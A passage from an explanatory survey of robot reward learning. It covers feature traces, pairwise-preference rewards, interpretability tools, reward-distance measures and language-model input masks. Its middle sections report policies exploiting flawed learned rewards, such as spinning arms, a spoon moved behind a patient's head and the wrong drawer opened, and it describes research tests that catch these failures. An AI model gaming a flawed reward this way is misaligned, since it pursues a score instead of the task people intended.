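The new weight starts at zero, and the robot then updates its weights again using the push that its original features could not explain. If the laptop feature totals 6 along the planned trajectory and 2 along the pushed one, a step size of 0.1 raises the new weight from 0 to 0.4. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, so an accidental change in height no longer affects the height weight.

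The result is a linear cost function in which one feature is a neural network. The person who taught the robot this feature knows what it represents, which is not true of the hidden features in an ordinary neural cost function. An engineer can plot the feature's value across the arm's workspace and check whether it peaks above the laptop.

### Tests against a neural reward learned from demonstrations

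Bobu and colleagues taught a real seven-joint JACO arm six features, including height above the table, the cup's tilt, horizontal distance from a laptop, and a personal space that extended three times as far in front of a person as to the sides. The researchers provided the traces themselves and compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features. The feature for passing between two objects was harder, and the network learned only its general shape.

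They then compared the complete method with a maximum entropy IRL baseline that used a neural reward similar to the one in guided cost learning. The baseline learned from demonstrations of the whole task. When only one feature was missing, its network also received the designed features the robot already had.

| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Result compared with the neural baseline |
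|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Researchers, real arm | More accurate reward with any amount of data |
| One missing feature | Novices, simulator | More accurate reward |
| A reward with one simple feature, from scratch | Researchers, real arm | Baseline also good with enough data |
| A reward with two or three features, from scratch | Researchers, real arm | More accurate reward and better trajectories |
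| Rewards with one to three features, from scratch | Novices, simulator | No reliable advantage |

With one feature missing, each method received up to ten traces or demonstrations. Demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces 31, so the baseline, which learned from demonstrations, had more data. The reward built from traces still had lower error throughout (p < 0.0001), and its error fell steadily as the number of traces grew. The baseline's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received. The researchers also planned movements between 100 new pairs of start and goal positions, and the reward built from traces led to better movements under the true reward.

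Bobu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Traces let the robot learn what matters separately from how much it matters, while with demonstrations it has to learn both at once. Traces also cover bad states, such as hovering directly over the laptop, which a good demonstration avoids. Finally, traces rank individual states, whereas a demonstration provides evidence only about the total reward of a trajectory.

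The comparison gave feature traces an advantage, because the true reward was always a weighted sum of a few features and the teacher knew exactly which one to teach. The neural baseline had to discover both. Linearity alone does not explain the result, because a linear reward over random network features did worse than the neural baseline. But feature traces and the neural baseline also used different kinds of human data, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the reward's form.

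The researchers also supplied knowledge through their choice of inputs. The network learned much better features when it was given precomputed positions than when it had to work out the gripper's position from the arm's seven joint angles. Too many inputs also caused problems, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. In the main experiments it therefore received either 27 position coordinates or the gripper's orientation, depending on the feature. Giving it both made the personal-space feature significantly worse, as well as the laptop feature when the laptop was in a new place. With only the nine coordinates of the gripper and the two objects, the network could learn the detailed shape of the difficult "between objects" feature. An automatic procedure chose correctly between position and orientation about 85% of the time.

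### What novices could teach

Twelve novices with technical backgrounds taught three features, using ten traces for each. The pandemic ruled out sessions with the real arm, so they dragged a simulated one with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Their features were much closer to the researchers' features than to an untrained network. The difference between novices and researchers was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with twelve people this is weak evidence that the two groups taught equally well.

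When the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' features produced better rewards than the baseline, even though the baseline learned from the researchers' demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage disappeared when the reward was built entirely from features that novices had taught. Errors in several features presumably add up, with no accurate designed features to compensate for them. Using a mouse may also be part of the reason, since it is hard to trace a three-dimensional path on a flat screen.

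The researchers also told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. An owner who has just pushed the arm probably knows why, but may not be able to express the reason through traces. Bobu and colleagues expected difficulty with abstract qualities such as comfort, and with sudden limits, where the feature's value changes abruptly instead of gradually. It may be easier to say what matters in words, the approach taken in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026).

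### One neural feature beside four designed ones

Designers can also train a network to find a missing feature that no one has identified. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) keeps four hand-coded driving features: lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car. It adds a fifth, computed by a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The reward is still a weighted sum of all five.

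In the simulated scene, another car moves from the right lane into the middle one. Fifteen licensed drivers each saw 100 pairs of trajectories for their own car and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The model's formula for the probability that a person chooses one trajectory over the other is the same as the one for pairs of states on a feature trace, except that the trajectories' total rewards replace the feature values.

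Training adjusted the network and the five weights to make the recorded choices more likely. Each person's network had about 600 parameters but was trained on only 70 choices, so overfitting was a serious risk. The team trained each network 40 times, used the remaining 30 choices to select the five best versions, and tested those versions on 75 further pairs.

The learned feature made the predictions more accurate for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The hand-coded features already used all of these in some form, so the improvement came from using them differently. For example, the hand-coded lane feature measures distance to the nearest lane centre and treats all three lanes alike, whereas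 the network could favour one of them.

Katz and colleagues tried to interpret the learned feature by varying one or two inputs while holding the others fixed. For the first participant, the feature had a sharp peak when the car pointed straight down the road. The hand-coded heading feature penalises driving backwards much more than driving sideways, but the learned one gave both about the same low value. Across positions, the learned feature was low off the road and close to the other car, and highest just to that car's left. The team interpreted this as a wish to keep up with traffic.

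The map was also perfectly symmetrical between the front and rear of the other car, because the network's input gave the distance between the cars but not which was ahead. The network therefore couldn't represent a preference for leading or following, even if the driver had one. When the team added an input comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds, the new map showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The extra input did not have the same effect for every driver.

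Adding a learned feature also changes the meaning of the weights on the designed features. For some participants, the network favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Someone who looked only at the weights on the four designed features would have thought these drivers cared unusually strongly about going straight. Reading a mixed reward correctly requires examining the network and the weights together, but the network has four inputs, so any plot shows only a slice of what it does.

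The best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all participants with the hand-coded features alone, but varied more with the mixed rewards, which included the learned feature. All the mixed-reward trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions except that of the third participant, the one for whom training had failed to improve the predictions. Katz and colleagues consider the variety a sign of better personalisation. The improved predictions support this, but they did not ask participants whether they preferred their own trajectory to someone else's.

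### Editing the scene instead of moving the robot

Feature traces, like ordinary pushes, can't show which of two neighboring objects mattered, because moving an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) change the scene instead of the motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the arm's speed, posture and path stay the same, only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

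The original network from Feature Expansive Reward Learning could not learn the laptop feature from such edits. It produced small patches of high value directly above the laptop and missed the rest of the area. Ngui and colleagues attribute this failure to the network's inputs, which describe the robot's state and the objects' positions but not how they relate. Those inputs don't indicate that moving the laptop ten centimetres left has the same effect on the separation between laptop and gripper as moving the gripper ten centimetres right.

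Their relational model builds this in. For every object, it computes the gripper's position relative to the object, the distance to the object's centre and outline, the object's type, and attributes such as whether it is open or fragile. It also includes the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. One small network $g$ turns each object's list $r_o$ into a score, and a soft maximum combines the scores:

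$$0.5\,\log \sum_{o} \exp\big(g(r_o)/0.5\big)$$

If the laptop scores 3 and a cup scores 0, the result is 3.001, so the more important object almost entirely determines the value. A final step rescales the result to a number between 0 and 1. The team also tested two graph models, which take the positions of the objects and their corners as input and learn the relations themselves.

| Scene and type of correction | Original network | Relational model | Graph models |
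|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, person moves the robot | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Learned the feature, one with more data |
| Laptop, person edits the scene | Small patches above the laptop | Learned the feature | Area much too wide |
| Laptop beside a harmless cup, person moves the robot | Avoided the area around both | Avoided the area around both | Avoided the area around both |
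| Laptop beside a harmless cup, person edits the scene | No link to the laptop | Close to the true feature | Area too wide |

In the third row, every model failed because the corrections did not contain the necessary information. Moving the laptop away from the cup provided that information, but only the relational model used it well. Its advantage came from relations that engineers had designed. These relations are also features, though more general than "distance to laptop".

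Those relations also limit what the model can learn. It pairs the gripper with one object at a time, so it could not learn that an open cup next to a laptop is a problem. The graph models connect objects to one another, so they could in principle represent this.

The graph models also did better in a test where the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers gave each model traces with an open cup and an equal number with a closed one, marked as showing no preference. The original network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph models' error with the closed cup was close to zero.

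Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and trained each model five times per setting. They have yet to test whether other people would choose helpful edits, or when people would rather move the robot. They also entered the object types and attributes by hand, so the model would again be unable to learn a preference that depends on an unlisted attribute, such as whether the laptop is switched on. They plan to replace the list with learned descriptions of objects.

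## Reaching, feeding and scratching: learned rewards that test well and fail in use

Katz and colleagues tested their driving rewards mainly by how well they predicted choices left out of the training data. A reward can pass this test and still lead to bad behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained neural rewards that correctly ranked more than 90% of new pairs of trajectories. Simulated robots that maximised these rewards spun their arms, moved a spoon behind a patient's head, or flailed around an itch.

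### Learning from pairwise preferences

The learner gets pairs of trajectories and a label for each pair showing which one is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies feature traces and Katz and colleagues' driving rewards, gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A as

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r$ is the total reward along a trajectory. This is the maximum entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and if B leads by 2, it is 88%.

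Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in the third, it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each simulator has a built-in true reward, which the team used to label the pairs, so human inconsistency did not affect the main results.

To get trajectories of varied quality, they trained an expert on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. Pairing 324 trajectories with one another gave 52,326 training pairs. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories. They then trained a policy on each learned reward for a million steps.

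| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward of its own policy | Learned reward of the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the bad policies scored higher on the learned reward than the good ones in all three tasks. The reinforcement learning algorithm therefore did not cause the failures, because if it had failed to maximise the learned reward, the resulting policies would have scored low on it.

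More data barely helped with two of the tasks, but it raised success at feeding from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. On the simulated running task Half-Cheetah, by contrast, the reward learned from the largest data set correctly gave a higher score to the policy trained on the true reward. That task's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

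### The spoon behind the head

For feeding, the network's inputs included the spoon's position minus the mouth's position along each axis. In most of the training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where this difference is negative along one axis. The network learned to reward an increase in the difference, when it should have rewarded a decrease in its absolute value. With invented positions and a weight of one, the two rules compare as follows:

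| Spoon position | Signed difference | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | +20 | −20 | +20 |

The rules agree wherever the training data are plentiful, so training did little to push the network toward computing an absolute value. The network was expressive enough to do so, since two hidden units can compute an absolute value as $\max(0,d) + \max(0,-d)$.

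An engineer could have supplied the missing knowledge by designing a feature for distance to the mouth, without needing any examples from behind the head. If a weighted sum penalises that distance, moving the spoon from the mouth to behind the head always lowers the reward.

Using distance to the mouth would not have fixed everything. Distance alone makes a position 15 centimetres behind the mouth as good as one 15 centimetres in front, although only the one in front is useful for feeding. If the network also kept its other inputs, it could still reward irrelevant joint angles or arm movements. Distance also doesn't show whether there is still food on the spoon.

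Tien and colleagues tested that last problem by removing the inputs that describe the food. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% for a reward learned with all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even without those inputs, because the true reward still fell when the food spilled. Results also varied with the setup, since the learned reward in the main feeding experiment reached only 60% success, compared with the 97% here.

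The scratching task directly tests a designed feature. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the information it needed to detect a scratch, including the tool's previous position, but it never learned the rule, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Adding one input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened improved performance dramatically. This is strong evidence that a high-level feature can be hard to learn from low-level inputs, though the added input also gave the network one of the main terms of the true reward.

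### Irrelevant inputs, larger networks and noisy labels

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving. The reward network also received eight inputs that don't directly affect the true reward, including the joints' angles and speeds. In the training data, fast movement was very weakly correlated with high reward, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but a policy could collect a large learned reward by spinning much faster than any arm in the training data. Removing all eight inputs improved performance drastically, and adding them back reduced it almost in proportion to how many were added. For feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the misleading input was one that the true reward depends on.

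Increasing the network's size didn't reliably help either. Only the feeding task with the largest data set improved steadily as the network grew.

The team also simulated four kinds of imperfect labelling, such as random mistakes and skipping pairs in which both trajectories were bad. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Choosing the reward with the best validation score, as is normal in machine learning, would therefore have led to worse behaviour.

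### Why optimisation finds errors that held-out tests miss

Suppose a learned reward ranks 10,000 possible behaviours correctly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Only 0.02% of pairs include that behaviour, so the reward ranks the other 99.98% correctly, but an optimiser that finds the highest reward will always choose the worst behaviour.

Held-out pairs measure a learned reward's average error on behaviours like those in the training data, while optimisation searches for behaviour with an unusually high score, which can come from good behaviour or from an error in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of preference learning, therefore considers whether a reward is reliable in the regions that optimisation will lead to. Test pairs from the same source as the training pairs may contain almost nothing from those regions.

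The pairs in Tien and colleagues' study were also fairly easy to rank. The trajectories had six levels of randomness, so if each level was equally common, about 84% of pairs compared trajectories from different levels. Many cues separate a competent arm from one that moves at random, so a network can rank such pairs well without finding the cue that matters.

The obvious remedies did not work. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike the training data and penalised the policy for it, but the policy exploited errors in the classifier too and performed even worse. They also collected ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled new comparisons, updated the reward and policy, and repeated this 50 times. Guided cost learning had relied on similar feedback to correct its costs, but here the policies remained poor. The researchers described this experiment as preliminary.

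Accuracy can also fail to predict how quickly a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of language model training, that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a policy can improve much more slowly with the more accurate reward than with the less accurate one. A reward may rank every output correctly but give nearly equal scores to those the policy currently produces, so the policy has little to learn from.

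### Comparisons that separate the possible reasons

When two explanations fit every training pair, a learner needs data that tell them apart. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with exactly two explanations, size and colour. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube was always the same colour. A reward learned from camera images for the pulling task ranked 100% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 5% when the researchers swapped the colours, so the network had learned to rank the pairs almost entirely by colour.

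Training one reward on four tasks raised accuracy on the swapped pulling task to 59%, presumably because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Adding the stated reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 98%. The method uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation, then trains the network so that differences along that direction explain the preference while everything else contributes equally to both trajectories. Stating the reason gives the network much the same information as a designed size feature. But the team generated the preferences and reasons by computer, and real people may give vague or mistaken reasons.

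Another approach is to choose comparisons more carefully. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a task in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so a network may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. The paper's algorithm picks the trajectory whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward and inserts it into a sorted list, which also shows how it compares with every trajectory already in the list. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The method had the highest average in five of six tasks, but with only five runs per task, the statistical evidence is fairly weak.

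A selection rule can only choose behaviour that is in the data set. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot data sets contain too few failures because researchers filter them out. They tested three camera-based rewards against human judgements of real robots. The rewards ranked 72 to 77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing, but only 52 to 62% on tool use; guessing would give 50%. In one of their own recordings, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told not to hit, and all three rewards stayed high.

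### Saliency maps and handmade inputs

An engineer who suspects that a linear reward is wrong can start by checking its weights. For a neural reward, the nearest equivalent is a saliency map, which shows how much a small change in each input would change the output. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied saliency maps to a reward network for a grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The network received images from before and after each move. To compute the true reward, it would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second.

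The saliency map showed that the network used almost nothing from the first image. The researchers guessed that it gave a reward whenever no goal was visible in the second image, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They then made images to test this. When they deleted the goal, the reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they included two goals and put the agent on one of them, the reward was close to 0.

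Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward despite this seemingly serious fault, even on a grid with two goals. The fault would matter if the agent could reach an object that deletes every goal. Saliency maps and handmade inputs can show that a reward uses the wrong rule, but not whether the rule will cause bad behaviour in a given environment.

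The same happened in the video game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mainly on the on-screen score. Hiding the score made the reward much noisier, but a policy trained on this noisier reward still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

A map can also miss a serious fault if the engineer makes it from the wrong trajectories. Tien and colleagues made their feeding map from the behaviour of a policy that had already gone wrong. It showed that the learned reward kept rising with the signed difference after the spoon passed the mouth, when a correct reward would start to fall. A map made only from ordinary approaches would have looked fine, because the correct and incorrect rewards both rise as the spoon approaches from in front of the face.

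### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

Some of what looks strange in a learned reward may be harmless potential shaping. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) try to remove this shaping before anyone looks at the reward, by searching for the shaping function $h$ that makes the reward as simple as possible. They measure simplicity either by the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, or by how little the reward changes from one step to the next.

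Suppose an agent three steps from a goal receives rewards of 1, 1 and 2 on the way there. Without discounting, shaping adds the change in $h$ to each reward. If $h$ is the number of steps remaining, it falls by 1 at each step, so the shaped rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The best behaviour is the same, but the shaped rewards make it easier to see that only reaching the goal matters.

On small grids, the method recovered simple rewards that the researchers had disguised with shaping. Rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences remained noisy, and noise that shaping cannot remove is probably error in the learned reward. But a person looking at a noisy plot still has to work out which errors matter. Two rewards with the same best policy can also differ in how easily an algorithm learns from them, so the simplified reward may not show what a robot trained on the original will do. When a task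 has too many situations to plot, the display covers only a sample, which may leave out situations involving the back of the patient's head.

### Explaining a reward with contrasting behaviour

Wehner and colleagues' pairs of trajectories, described earlier, are easier to imagine than a map of gradients. Their search starts from a trajectory of the trained policy and looks for a short, similar alternative with a clearly different reward. A large difference in reward mattered most for teaching the second network. To save time, the search discards any action to which the policy gives a probability below 0.3%, so it can miss an error that the policy has not yet learned to exploit but might exploit after more training or in a new environment. Wehner and colleagues have not tested the explanations on people.

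Explanations also need testing against the reward itself, even when they sound plausible. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for rewards used to train language models, whose answers are much easier to edit than a robot's movements. If an explanation names some quality of the higher-scoring answer, adding that quality to the other answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. Only 36% of GPT-4o's explanations of one reward model passed both tests. Training an explainer on the test results raised its pass rate from 32% to 48%.

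### Measuring the distance between rewards

If the true reward is known, as in a simulator, a direct numerical comparison is possible. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC. It first puts each reward $R$ into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

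Here $S$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and $A$ is a randomly drawn action. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

The team tested EPIC in a maze. They measured distances on transitions from random movement and from a mixture of random and expert movement. They then trained new policies on each reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

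| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
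| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with good behaviour, even after the wall moved. Preference learning did well here, so the failures in Reacher and feeding are not inevitable. The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the distance misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A trained policy heads straight for that spot, but random movement rarely reaches it, so the distance looks tiny and the problem showed up only with the mixture.

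Tien and colleagues found the same weakness without designing their experiment to produce it. On the feeding task, they compared a reward learned from noisy labels with one learned from perfect labels. The noisy-label reward was closer to the true reward on the reward's training data, at a distance of 0.136 against 0.165. It was further away on behaviour from policy training, at 0.164 against 0.130, so choosing by distance on the training data alone would have meant choosing the worse reward.

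Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much performance a policy can lose, provided the chosen transitions cover what the policy does. The limit also grows with the overall size of the reward, including parts that no policy can influence. *STARC* (2023) proves that for this reason no measure built like EPIC can guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns available in an environment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly is feasible only in small environments, because it requires every possible transition. The most basic limitation is that measuring a learned reward's distance from the true reward requires knowing the true reward, and people usually learn a reward because they cannot write the true one down.

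### Testing a reward on the policy's own failures

A learned reward can be flawed even when training on it raises the success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a neural reward called Robometer that scores camera images. Success rose by 10 percentage points, but so did the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was completed raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2.

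Robometer gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the rate fell to 54%. Most failures in the test data were attempts that made no progress, and these made the reward look accurate.

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because both had higher rewards than the average attempt. The mistake could spread without earning more than success. If training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, the ideal policy weights each trajectory's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the trajectory's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The initial policy succeeded 17% of the time, with an average reward of 0.64, and opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 69% of attempts made no progress and averaged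 about 0.18. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average reward for its outcome, success rises to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. After training, the actual figures were 27% and 25%.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that an engineer can run before training. The engineer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes, and checks whether a known type of failure scores higher than the behaviour it could replace. The test was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one stacking task, it predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the robot went from doing so in 20% of attempts to 69%. The test needs at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. But the failure must already occur in those attempts, and someone must know to label it. The test would have missed the spoon behind the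 head if the initial policy never moved the spoon there.

The team also repaired the drawer reward. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position, rendered the images again, and scored the new images. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. On a real arm, policies trained with the original reward opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 11% for policies trained with the repaired reward. Both sets of policies succeeded at about the same rate.

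## Using language models to choose the inputs or write the reward

A reward network that scored cubes by colour instead of size improved once someone gave it the reason for the preferences. But people can't state a reason for every comparison, and engineers can't foresee every input that a network might misuse. Language models contain everyday knowledge that demonstrations leave out, for example that coffee damages laptops or that a toothbrush is not an art supply. Researchers have used this knowledge to pick the inputs a reward should ignore, to match new objects with familiar ones, and to write the whole reward as a program. In each case, the language model does part of a feature designer's job and can make the same mistakes. Unlike the vision-language models in the next section, it does not score the robot's behaviour itself.

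### Penalising responses to irrelevant inputs

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, trained a reward network for a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee near a laptop and a person. The network receives 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. It also receives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", so a single network can serve people with different preferences. Even with the instruction, the network can still use the wrong numbers. If the mug also happened to stay near the person in every demonstration, the network might reward closeness to the person instead of distance from the laptop.

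Masked IRL therefore gives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers to GPT-4o, which marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, it should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop and mark the other 13 numbers as irrelevant. The simplest way to use this mask is to set the irrelevant inputs to zero. Masked IRL leaves them in place and adds a penalty to the usual maximum entropy loss:

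$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for a relevant input and 0 for an irrelevant one, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with a random number between 0 and 1 added to input $j$. If the reward changes when an irrelevant input changes, the loss rises.

A wrongly masked input can still affect the reward if the demonstrations depend on it strongly, whereas a deleted input cannot, however much data there is. The linear case shows why. If the reward is a weighted sum, the random number changes it by $|w_j|/2$ on average, where $w_j$ is the input's weight, so each irrelevant input adds that amount to the penalty per state. Statisticians use the same kind of penalty, called the lasso, to remove unhelpful variables from a model. It keeps a weight at exactly zero unless changing the weight improves the fit to the data by more than it increases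 the penalty. Masked IRL's reward is a network, so the match with the lasso is only approximate.

The team tested the method on simulated people whose preferences depended on five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 preferences when the all-zero case is excluded. The network received only the 19 raw numbers, not these features. The team trained it on 40 preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and tested whether it could predict which of two new trajectories a person would prefer. To do as well as Masked IRL, plain language conditioning needed about 4.7 times as much data on average, and deleting the inputs needed up to 33% more than Masked IRL.

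A mask helps only when the misleading input is irrelevant to the task. It would suit Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, where the network rewarded joint speed. It would not have stopped the spoon from going behind the patient's head, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which any sensible mask would keep.

### When the mask is wrong

The language model can make two kinds of mistake. It can keep an irrelevant input, which leaves the reward no worse than with plain language conditioning, or mask a relevant one, which makes training work against what the person wants. Hwang and colleagues measured both for instructions about a single object, including vague ones such as "Stay away" or just "Table".

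| Instruction | Share of kept inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that were kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

When the instructions were clear, every mistake was of the harmless kind. In the main experiment, where instructions could combine up to five preferences, the deletion method did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers suspect that the method was deleting inputs that mattered. Masked IRL used the same masks and still beat plain language conditioning.

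To clarify a vague instruction, another language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person said "Stay away" and the arm swung wide of the laptop, they probably meant the laptop. The correct instruction was among GPT-5's suggestions 76% of the time. The team ran this step five times and trained on the most accurate run. A robot in someone's home could not identify that run, so the results for vague instructions are somewhat optimistic.

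Two experts also recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. For each preference, the researchers took the recorded trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest and measured how far it fell short of the best one. Compared with plain language conditioning, Masked IRL reduced this shortfall by 59% with perfect masks and by 45% with masks from GPT-4o, so mistakes in the masks removed about a quarter of the improvement. Choosing from recorded trajectories is an easier test than having a robot optimize the reward, because the robot can't find strange behaviour that earns too high a reward, which is how the rewards in the previous section failed.

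Engineers still supplied some of the knowledge by hand. In the prompt, they told GPT-4o to use horizontal distance for bulky objects such as people, and explained which axis of the gripper points upwards. An engineer designing features would have made the same decisions but written them as formulas.

### Matching new objects with familiar ones

A mask doesn't help when a robot meets an object that was absent from training. Suppose a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush, and the table now holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, keep the learned reward as it is and change its inputs. Their reward is a weighted sum of features such as the gripper's distance from each object, and it works in new scenes as follows:

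1. GPT-4o compares the demonstrations with trajectories that the person did not prefer, and proposes an intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies".
2. In a new scene, GPT-4o matches each object with a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it a distractor.
3. The robot calculates the old reward as if the clay were a paintbrush, using the clay's actual position.

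The researchers simulated four tasks: carrying a mug without passing over things that water would damage, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack, and putting things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. As in the previous experiment, they measured how often the reward picked the trajectory the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the first two tasks and by 20% on the other two.

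The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by name, or by asking GPT-4o without telling it the intent. Matching by appearance treated a broomstick as similar to a paintbrush, matching by name treated a toothbrush as similar to it, and both treated clay as unlike the paintbrush. Without the intent, GPT-4o often labelled relevant objects as distractors. General knowledge was therefore not enough, and the robot needed the demonstrations to identify which kind of similarity mattered. On a real Franka arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone over similar-looking distractors, but the test covered only two tasks with four candidate objects at a time.

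If the inferred intent is wrong, GIFT can fail completely on some objects. A few demonstrations with a paintbrush fit both "pack art supplies," which includes clay and a sketchbook, and "set aside painting supplies," which excludes them. The prompt also has GPT-4o describe categories instead of particular objects, so someone who wants to protect one expensive laptop may get a robot that avoids all electronics. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose the wrong level of generality and that GIFT does not yet measure its confidence or decline to answer.

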